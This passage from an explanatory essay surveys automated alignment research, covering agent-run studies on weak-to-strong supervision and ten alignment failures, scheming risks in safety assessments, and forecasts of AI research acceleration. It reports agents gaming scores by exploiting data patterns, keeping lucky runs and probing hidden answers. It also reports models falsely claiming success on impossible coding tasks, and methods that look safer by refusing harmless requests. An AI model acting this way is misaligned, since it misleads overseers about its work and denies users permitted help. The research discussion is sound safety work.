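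The packages that *From Prose to Properties* builds on include a record of abandoned directions, which would help a reviewer judge how much the published result owes to luck. However, the record will be incomplete if the process that writes it leaves things out. A conference has to rely on the files that authors submit, whereas a laboratory that trains its own agents controls the computers and can log every run where the agent can't delete it.

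Even a complete log doesn't show whether the agent chose a fair comparison. In ResearchArena, all three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their papers mentioned newer ones. Such a comparison can be accurate and reproducible but give little evidence about whether the new method is worth using. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to know which methods currently work best, as the original authors who graded the shadow evaluations did. A language model can search for recent papers, but deciding which of them make a fair comparison takes research judgement, the same ability that training with the judge is supposed to develop.

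## Do such judges work for alignment research?

Automated scores work well for alignment problems that researchers can turn into a measurement. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic gave Claude agents such problems, and the agents' best methods scored higher than those of the human researchers in the comparison. Both studies used the scores to guide a search, and neither trained the model that did the research. Other parts of alignment research, including the final judgement of whether a model is safe, have no comparable score.

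### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The aim is to train the strong model without teaching it the weak model's mistakes.

The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, they had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

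*PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)*

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 65% using the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.25. At a PGR of 1, the student does as well as it would with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code, and each started with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few kinds of method and scored lower.

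Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them. This reached a PGR of 0.68, nearly three times the human result. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own and try many of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that research taste may matter less if agents can try enough different ideas. That is plausible here, where each training run took less than two hours, but less plausible for experiments that take thousands of GPU-hours.

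The 0.97 figure is also not a true held-out result, because the agents used the test to choose between methods. They could not see the test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted, by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping lucky runs, and using the scores to learn about the hidden answers. When the researchers closed some of these loopholes, the agents found others.

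Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

The researchers then used Anthropic's production systems to try one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4. This method estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiments, but here it improved performance by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models used to find them.

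### Ten alignment failures

The second study, published in August 2026, covered more problems and had stronger safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, one at a time. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

1. It read a shared survey of earlier research and the results so far.
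2. It wrote a short paper describing a new training method, before seeing any results.
3. It submitted its code to a monitoring model, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. It trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. It received a score from a separate program.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

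*share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to work on every benchmark to score well. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If a method brings no improvement on any one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

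| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
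| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each failure also had one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model. For further tests, the researchers selected from the leading methods for each failure the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

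The last test used Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios that might provoke bad behaviour and then grades the conversations. The chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every comparison. This is the strongest of the tests, because Petri was not used to choose the methods. However, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

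All ten reported methods also lowered the model's scores for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but these tests had only 200 or 300 questions each, so a drop of less than about 11 points could go undetected. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability, which is a better description of these results.

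### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

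The agents' lead over the best human ideas varied by problem. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues report that the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while the agents closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, although the average human proposal was much weaker.

The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, luck alone would have put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. The geometric mean also made it hard to succeed on the first attempt, because an idea that missed one benchmark scored zero until someone adjusted it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general ability scored above zero.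 Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give the researchers the same feedback and number of attempts.

A second experiment tested whether human guidance helped. The agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores, but both had read a survey of published work, and most of their methods followed it closely. The agents' main strength was refining known approaches. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on earlier research.

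Chen and colleagues also used a language model to judge novelty. In runs on sycophancy and power seeking, agents could train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5, after searching the web for similar work, rated it surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from about 40 out of 100 to about 65, and their benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the original winner, but the one for sycophancy was worse. The novelty requirement led agents to more unusual ideas, but the ratings were a poor guide to which ideas would carry over to new situations.

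### When the score is too narrow

Using several benchmarks was essential. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a team of agents that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not used, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

The researchers repeated this test on jailbreaks with three teams, each using a different benchmark. All three raised the scores on their own benchmarks, but on the tests they had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

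With a single benchmark, the easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. The same thing happened when agents spent a week working on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The top submission scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable one scored 21.6. The researchers could add a check for this shortcut only because they had foreseen it.

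Scores may become less informative near the top of the ranking, even with several benchmarks. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different places in the ranking. Petri scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Untrained model | Method from the middle of the ranking | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

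Methods at the top of the ranking did little or no better in the audits than methods in the middle. This could be an early sign of overoptimisation, but the researchers audited only four methods for each failure, which is too few to rule out slow improvement. Whether it is overoptimisation would matter more in training, because a policy could raise the score much further than a 48-hour search did.

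The agents sometimes tried to cheat in this study too. A monitoring model found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), most of which involved rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 methods was among those reported. The monitor may also have missed some attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more strongly motivated by reward could manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring. Training agents on these scores might produce that motivation.

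The most realistic experiment used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The audit also covered only ten failures, and a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

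A laboratory could use scores like these as execution rewards. Training 25,600 methods for half an hour each would take 12,800 GPU-hours, plus evaluation time. That is about 1% of what Lin and colleagues estimated for the same number of pretraining experiments. So for alignment problems with good benchmarks, the compute needed for experiments is not a serious obstacle to training a research policy.

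### How much alignment research has a score?

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a clear metric improved | Reducing sycophancy or reward hacking |
| Normal science | They use experiments, testable predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned in other ways |
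| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Identifying dangers from future systems, or planning an overall strategy for making them safe |

Research is conceptual in this sense if there is no way to test it when someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because scientists could check it with mathematics and experiments. Research can also move from one kind to another. For example, researchers proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge before models were good enough to try it, and such proposals have since become easier to test.

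Both Anthropic studies fall into the first category. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about automating the second. Scientists have a good record of evaluating experimental work in fields such as physics and biology, and AI experiments also run at computer speed and let researchers look inside the system. Automated reviewers of papers and code could help, but they would need to become much more reliable.

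Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research. People have long disagreed about philosophy and the long-term future, and argument alone rarely settles these disputes. A judge trained on experts' opinions would therefore have no agreed standard to learn, as with the political science questions in Hall and Myers's test.

Some alignment failures lack a score simply because nobody has built a benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be too new to have one, or may have seemed too minor in weaker models to need one. Until someone notices the problem and finds a way to measure it, agents have no score to improve.

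### How undetected errors could mislead a safety assessment

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that a plan for automating alignment research could fail disastrously even if no AI agent tries to sabotage it. In this plan, each generation of agents helps with the alignment research for the next. At every stage, people and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy the model and it joins the research.

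They are concerned with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task must meet both conditions to count. It is difficult to write down what makes a picture show a bus, for instance, but people recognise one reliably, so the task is not hard to supervise. It is much harder to judge what an honesty test on today's models implies about a far more capable model.

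Training on human approval would not solve this problem, because it would remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. As in the earlier example, the judge would have a blind spot, but here the human experts share it and so cannot correct the judge. Lin and colleagues could correct their predictor by running experiments, but no safe experiment can show directly whether a future model would turn against its developers.

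The agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.

Even if every study is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine them. Suppose developers start out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and they run ten tests. A safe model always passes, while a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

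Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every one. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times as high as before. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the probability cannot fall below 9% unless someone checks the assumption. AI agents might make this problem worse, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same assumptions. They could also produce so many studies that reviewers have little time to look for shared assumptions.

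Bowkis and colleagues show how a safety assessment could mislead people, but don't estimate how likely this is. They acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses, and say that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. In most fields, later experiments and practical experience expose mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is different because developers might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

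### Feedback that is unsafe to obtain

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the same institute, describes this difference as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give the wrong answer.

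Capabilities research has fairly good ways to get feedback at different levels of risk. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and eventually let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the developer can survive some failures and learn from them. A research idea may be hard to judge at first, but a good one should eventually improve benchmark results.

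Alignment research may have no safe, direct way to test whether its methods work on superintelligent systems, whose abilities would far exceed those of people. The direct test would be to deploy such a system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer feedback comes from studying weaker models or asking experts whether the research looks good, but either could be misleading. A judge trained on this feedback would be no more trustworthy than the feedback.

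This argument applies mainly to systems that could do irreversible harm. Developers can, for example, observe sycophancy in a chatbot, correct it, and check whether the correction worked. Griffin therefore sees the disagreement as partly about how much this kind of work reveals about superhuman systems, and partly about whether AI progress will be gradual or come in sudden jumps.

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one should be a good guide to the next, but small risks add up over many generations. If each safety assessment had an independent 5% chance of approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

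### Could the measurable problems help with the rest?

Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no measurable outcome. Human experts would be the weak teacher, grading alignment research as well as they could, and the method would train a stronger model to grade it better than they do. That model could then serve as the judge for training a research policy.

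This would be a major advance, but current results are far from it. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, so developers can measure success only on questions with known answers and would have to trust that the method also works on the others. It might not, because a student can correct its teacher's mistakes only if it has another source of knowledge about the right answer. One of the agents' ideas failed on code when the student's own guesses were poor, and a strong model's first guesses about an unsolved alignment problem might also be poor.

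Another reply is that other fields share this problem. Carlsmith points out that companies also want AI systems to design products, plan business strategies and find treatments for cancer, all of which are hard to evaluate. These companies have strong commercial reasons to develop better ways of judging such work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. Biology and physics have also made steady progress, even though no single number measures it.

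Carlsmith thinks this is only partly reassuring. If a flawed judge leads to a failed training run, the developers can try again, but they may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment. Companies might also automate AI research first and solve the evaluation problems of other sciences only later, when AI systems are more powerful and more likely to be scheming.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a third possibility, using automated experiments to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Researchers could have two AI systems debate a question, one given the true answer and the other a false one, and see whether a judge who does not know the subject picks the true answer. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also test a model's forecasts on events after its training data ended. Each of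 these experiments has a known answer, so agents could run large numbers of them and keep the evaluation methods that work best.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments of this kind could lead to AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Those systems could then take on the conceptual problems. But someone would still have to decide whether to trust them, which is partly a conceptual problem too.

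Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers should look for better ways to evaluate such work, but they see unsolved problems in the two main approaches. One approach is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. This would be an alignment version of the research world models described earlier. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, predicting their results accurately would not help.

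The other approach is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check, as debate does. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The answers will also be related to each other, and no existing method combines related answers well, which is also the difficulty in the example of the ten tests.

One way to measure progress is to use finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and early results from such a project and comparing how well they continue it with what the human researchers did. Another way is to test whether a new method helps non-specialists reach the right conclusion on questions that only specialists can answer. Both kinds of test could show that a judge works beyond the tasks it was trained on, but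 only for questions that some people can already answer.

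## Would better judges speed up AI development more than alignment research?

A judge that could score every kind of research would probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because AI can already do more of the work in capabilities. A judge built for alignment tasks could speed up alignment research more. Even if capabilities research speeds up more, alignment research could still finish in time, because the amount of work left in the two fields may be very different.

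### A simple model of the two speeds

Suppose AI systems take over a share *p* of a field's work and do it ten times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed. Amdahl's law, which came up earlier in connection with computing time, gives

*overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/10)*

A better judge raises *p* because developers can then train models on tasks that had no trustworthy score before. The table starts with a share of 80% for capabilities research and 50% for alignment research, both invented to show how the formula behaves.

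| | Capabilities: share | Capabilities: speed | Alignment: share | Alignment: speed | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new judge | 80% | 3.57 | 50% | 1.82 | 1.96 |
| Judge adds 10 points to both | 90% | 5.26 | 60% | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Judge raises only alignment | 80% | 3.57 | 80% | 3.57 | 1.00 |

A judge that raises the automated share of work by ten percentage points in both fields widens the gap between their speedups. The work left for people falls by half in capabilities research, from 20% to 10%, but by only a fifth in alignment research, from 50% to 40%. To keep the ratio of the speedups at 1.96, alignment's automated share would have to rise by about 20 points while capabilities' share rose by 10.

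Whether a better judge speeds up AI development more than alignment research depends on how much of each field's work can already be handed over to AI, and on which tasks the judge covers. If alignment research had started with the larger share of its work handed over, the same judge would have sped it up more.

### Is relative pace the right measure?

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out in a footnote that progress in alignment and progress in capabilities can't be measured in the same unit. The important question is whether developers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems at that level exist.

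Suppose the next level of capability needs ten years of work at the old pace, and making it safe needs five years of alignment work. At the starting speeds in the table, the alignment work finishes after 2.75 years and the new systems arrive after 2.80, less than three weeks later. With the judge that helps both fields, the alignment work finishes sooner, after 2.30 years, but the new systems arrive after 1.90, so alignment is nearly five months late. With the judge that helps only alignment, the alignment work finishes 1.4 years early.

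In general, alignment is ready in time if

*capabilities speed / alignment speed < capabilities work needed / alignment work needed*

In the example, the right-hand side is 2. If alignment needed only two years of work, the right-hand side would be 5, and even the judge that widened the gap would leave plenty of time. If alignment needed eight years, the right-hand side would be 1.25, and alignment would be late without any new judge. Nobody knows the real figure, so a forecast of relative pace isn't enough to determine whether a judge makes the outcome safer.

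Developers can also choose to wait. In the example, a five-month delay would make up for the judge that helps both fields. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Under such a pause, the next level would arrive only when the safety work was ready, so the relative pace of the two fields would matter much less. Carlsmith also thinks restraint remains important even if AI can do alignment research, because developers still need time to use it.

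Researchers may also have to rebuild their judges for each new generation of models. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks for alignment failures need new material for each model as the old tasks become too easy. They did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Why capabilities research may gain more

Mistakes by a judge of capabilities research are easier to correct than mistakes by a judge of alignment research. Bad capabilities ideas eventually fail to improve benchmark results, but alignment research often has no equally safe final check.

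Many existing judges also measure capabilities directly, including the predictor Lin and colleagues used for their rewards. A company could use the same method on its own training recipes, and its everyday experiments would supply the records the predictor needs. Alignment researchers would have to find something to measure before they could use the method.

Capabilities research also has more data for training judges. Judges that learn from published work need thousands of papers, and Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few good examples and few experts who can give feedback.

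#### A forecast for ten areas of research

One attempt to combine these considerations is an informal forecast of which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. It covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. Its author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then combined these ratings with others from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A higher rating means the factor makes a large speed-up easier. The table shows the average ratings for the safety areas and for the capabilities areas.

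| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
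| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

The scores for AI development and alignment research overlap. Agent scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work as an agent) scored highest at 7.35, followed by the efficiency of training and running models at 7.09. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. But improvements to pretraining scored only 5.37 because they need so much computing power. That put them below interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control (methods meant to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned).

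Feedback quality accounts for almost all of the difference between the averages. If better judges raised the safety areas' average for feedback quality from 3.4 to 7.5 and nothing else changed, the safety areas' weighted average would rise to 6.39, nearly equal to the capabilities average. A judge that improved feedback equally in both groups would not change the difference.

These are one person's ratings after about a week of work, and the author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. The scores only rank the two fields, so a difference of 1.24 points can't be converted into months. But capabilities research still leads by 6.34 to 5.40 when the risk of scheming is left out.

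A critic of the forecast argued that it underrates a growing problem for capabilities research. Once models reliably finish week-long tasks, researchers need much longer tasks to test whether a change has improved the models, while many alignment experiments could still take minutes or hours. The problem would largely not affect pretraining, where prediction error is a good quick measure, or efficiency work, which keeps the model's abilities the same. Other capabilities research would need judges that use results on short tasks to predict performance on long ones. A breakthrough in such judges would remove a disadvantage that capabilities research is only beginning to face.

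### How much is AI already speeding up one company?

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that capabilities research has not needed a general judge to speed up. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

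The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is more relevant to work that already has a good measure of success than to open-ended research.

Even so, the result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could miss the change because the company's public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. That explanation is hard to defend once its unreleased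 models are included.

#### From overall progress to researchers' work

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how quickly researchers work, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
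2. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing. By now it might be about tenfold.

The second step uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function:

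*research speed = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)*

Cotra sets *a* to 0.5, which means that ten times as much effective labour makes research 3.2 times as fast. If alignment research depends more on labour, as the ten-area forecast suggests, its *a* would be higher. At 0.8, the same increase would make it 6.3 times as fast. So if AI were equally good at alignment research and AI development, alignment research could speed up more. Whether AI is equally good at both depends largely on whether developers can train it on alignment tasks, which is harder without judges for those tasks.

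Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to the tenfold estimate. This is weak support for that estimate, because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

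Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from models at that time was low.

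#### What the acceleration implies for timing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's results to revise its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's numbers, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

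All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Their methods give different dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
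| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it assumes that automation will keep speeding up further automation. When the forecasters also required it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, its predictions moved later. Most of the methods start from the same few months of data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

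Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If they are right about the date, alignment researchers have perhaps a year. At the starting speed in the model above, 1.82 times the old pace, they would complete less than two years' worth of work in that time. A new alignment judge would help only if researchers could build it, train on it and use the results within that year.

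METR's study also has no counterpart for alignment research. It can show that capabilities research has sped up, but not that the gap between the two fields has grown, because Anthropic's alignment research might have sped up too.

### Would companies build the judges anyway?

Alignment researchers who work on judges may worry about helping capabilities research. The usual reply is that companies will build such judges anyway, so one more safety team would make little difference to capabilities research. This extends Carlsmith's point that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems.

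In the model, the strength of this reply depends on timing. Suppose a safety team publishes a general judge of the kind in the table's second row. Without it, companies would have had an equivalent for capabilities research a month later, but nobody would have adapted one to alignment for a year. Capabilities research therefore runs for one month at a speed of 5.26 instead of 3.57, which adds about 1.7 months of work at a speed of 1. Alignment research runs for a year at 2.17 instead of 1.82, which adds about 4.3 months.

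If companies would have taken three months instead of one to build the judge themselves, capabilities research would gain about 5.1 months, more than alignment research would. The two gains are equal at roughly two and a half months. Whether publishing is harmless therefore depends on how soon companies would have built the judge, not just on whether they would have built it.

The reply is strongest when the judge is close to something companies already need, such as a predictor of training results. But a safety team also adds least in that case, because alignment researchers could often adapt the companies' version. The team has more influence on work that companies would neglect. Carlsmith notes that AI systems tend to be much better at tasks on which developers have spent specific effort, including setting up the right tools and fixing problems in training. Companies will not necessarily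 have a commercial incentive to direct that effort towards alignment.

### What could alignment research gain?

Alignment research may have more to gain from judges because it has so few of them. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment work into four categories by how easily AI can take it over.

| Category | Example in alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
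|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of safety tests on a new model | Nearly all automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Week-long projects possible by mid-2027 on recent trends |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as fast, with no large jump within 18 months |
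| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research direction to pursue | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks alignment research is mostly stuck in the third category, and reports that in three of five research agendas, researchers explicitly say they have not found the right precise questions. The last two categories would benefit most from new ways to check claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into predictions that researchers can test.

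A variation on the model shows why. Suppose half of alignment research is technical work that AI makes ten times as fast, and the other half is defining questions and setting direction, which it makes twice as fast:

*overall speed = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/2) = 3.33*

Speeding up the technical half 100 times would raise the overall speed to only 3.92 times the original. Speeding up the other half four times instead of twice would raise it to 5.71 times. On these assumptions, a modestly useful judge of research questions would raise overall speed more than an enormous improvement in engineering.

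Such a judge would be hard to build, and Africa's forecast is an informed opinion with little data behind the third category. The forecast could also be wrong in the other direction, since Africa suggests that research taste might emerge from general reasoning ability, in which case models could acquire it suddenly without a special judge.

#### Catching false claims

Judges that detect false claims have a more immediate use in alignment. A reviewer that compares a paper with its code and logs can also check whether an AI agent has done what it reported. Developers already need such checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

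The same judge would help capabilities research, since a company wastes money when it builds on fabricated results. But a false safety claim is more likely to go undetected, so catching it early is more valuable. This advantage applies only to claims that can be checked against the records. Such a judge would not detect that an honestly reported, reproducible safety test had measured the wrong thing.

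#### Barriers that a judge would not remove

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that useful automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that the main bottleneck is structural barriers rather than intelligence. It criticises the idea that alignment research will speed up along with the risks simply because AI becomes more capable. Some researchers and forecasters have built on that idea to predict a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will happen.

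If AI did all alignment research at ten times the old speed, a critical period of nine months would produce seven and a half years' worth of work. But suppose 30% of the work consists of institutional tasks that AI does not speed up, however good the judges are. Doing the rest ten times as fast would then raise the overall speed to only 2.70 times the old one, and the same nine months would produce about two years' worth.

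This is a serious objection to plans that leave most alignment work until the end. It is less directly relevant to which field would speed up more, because capabilities research needs institutions too. But companies have had strong commercial reasons to build the teams, computing clusters and internal tools that capabilities research requires. If alignment research lacks the equivalent, a judge that works for both fields would help capabilities first, because more people would be ready to use it.

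### Sharing or withholding the work

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

The explanation covers research know-how in general and does not mention judges, but it weakens the claim that companies would quickly discover everything for themselves. If Anthropic's methods could speed up its rivals, not all of them have those methods yet, and a published judge could also help companies that are behind. The redactions are also bad for safety, because outside researchers cannot check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

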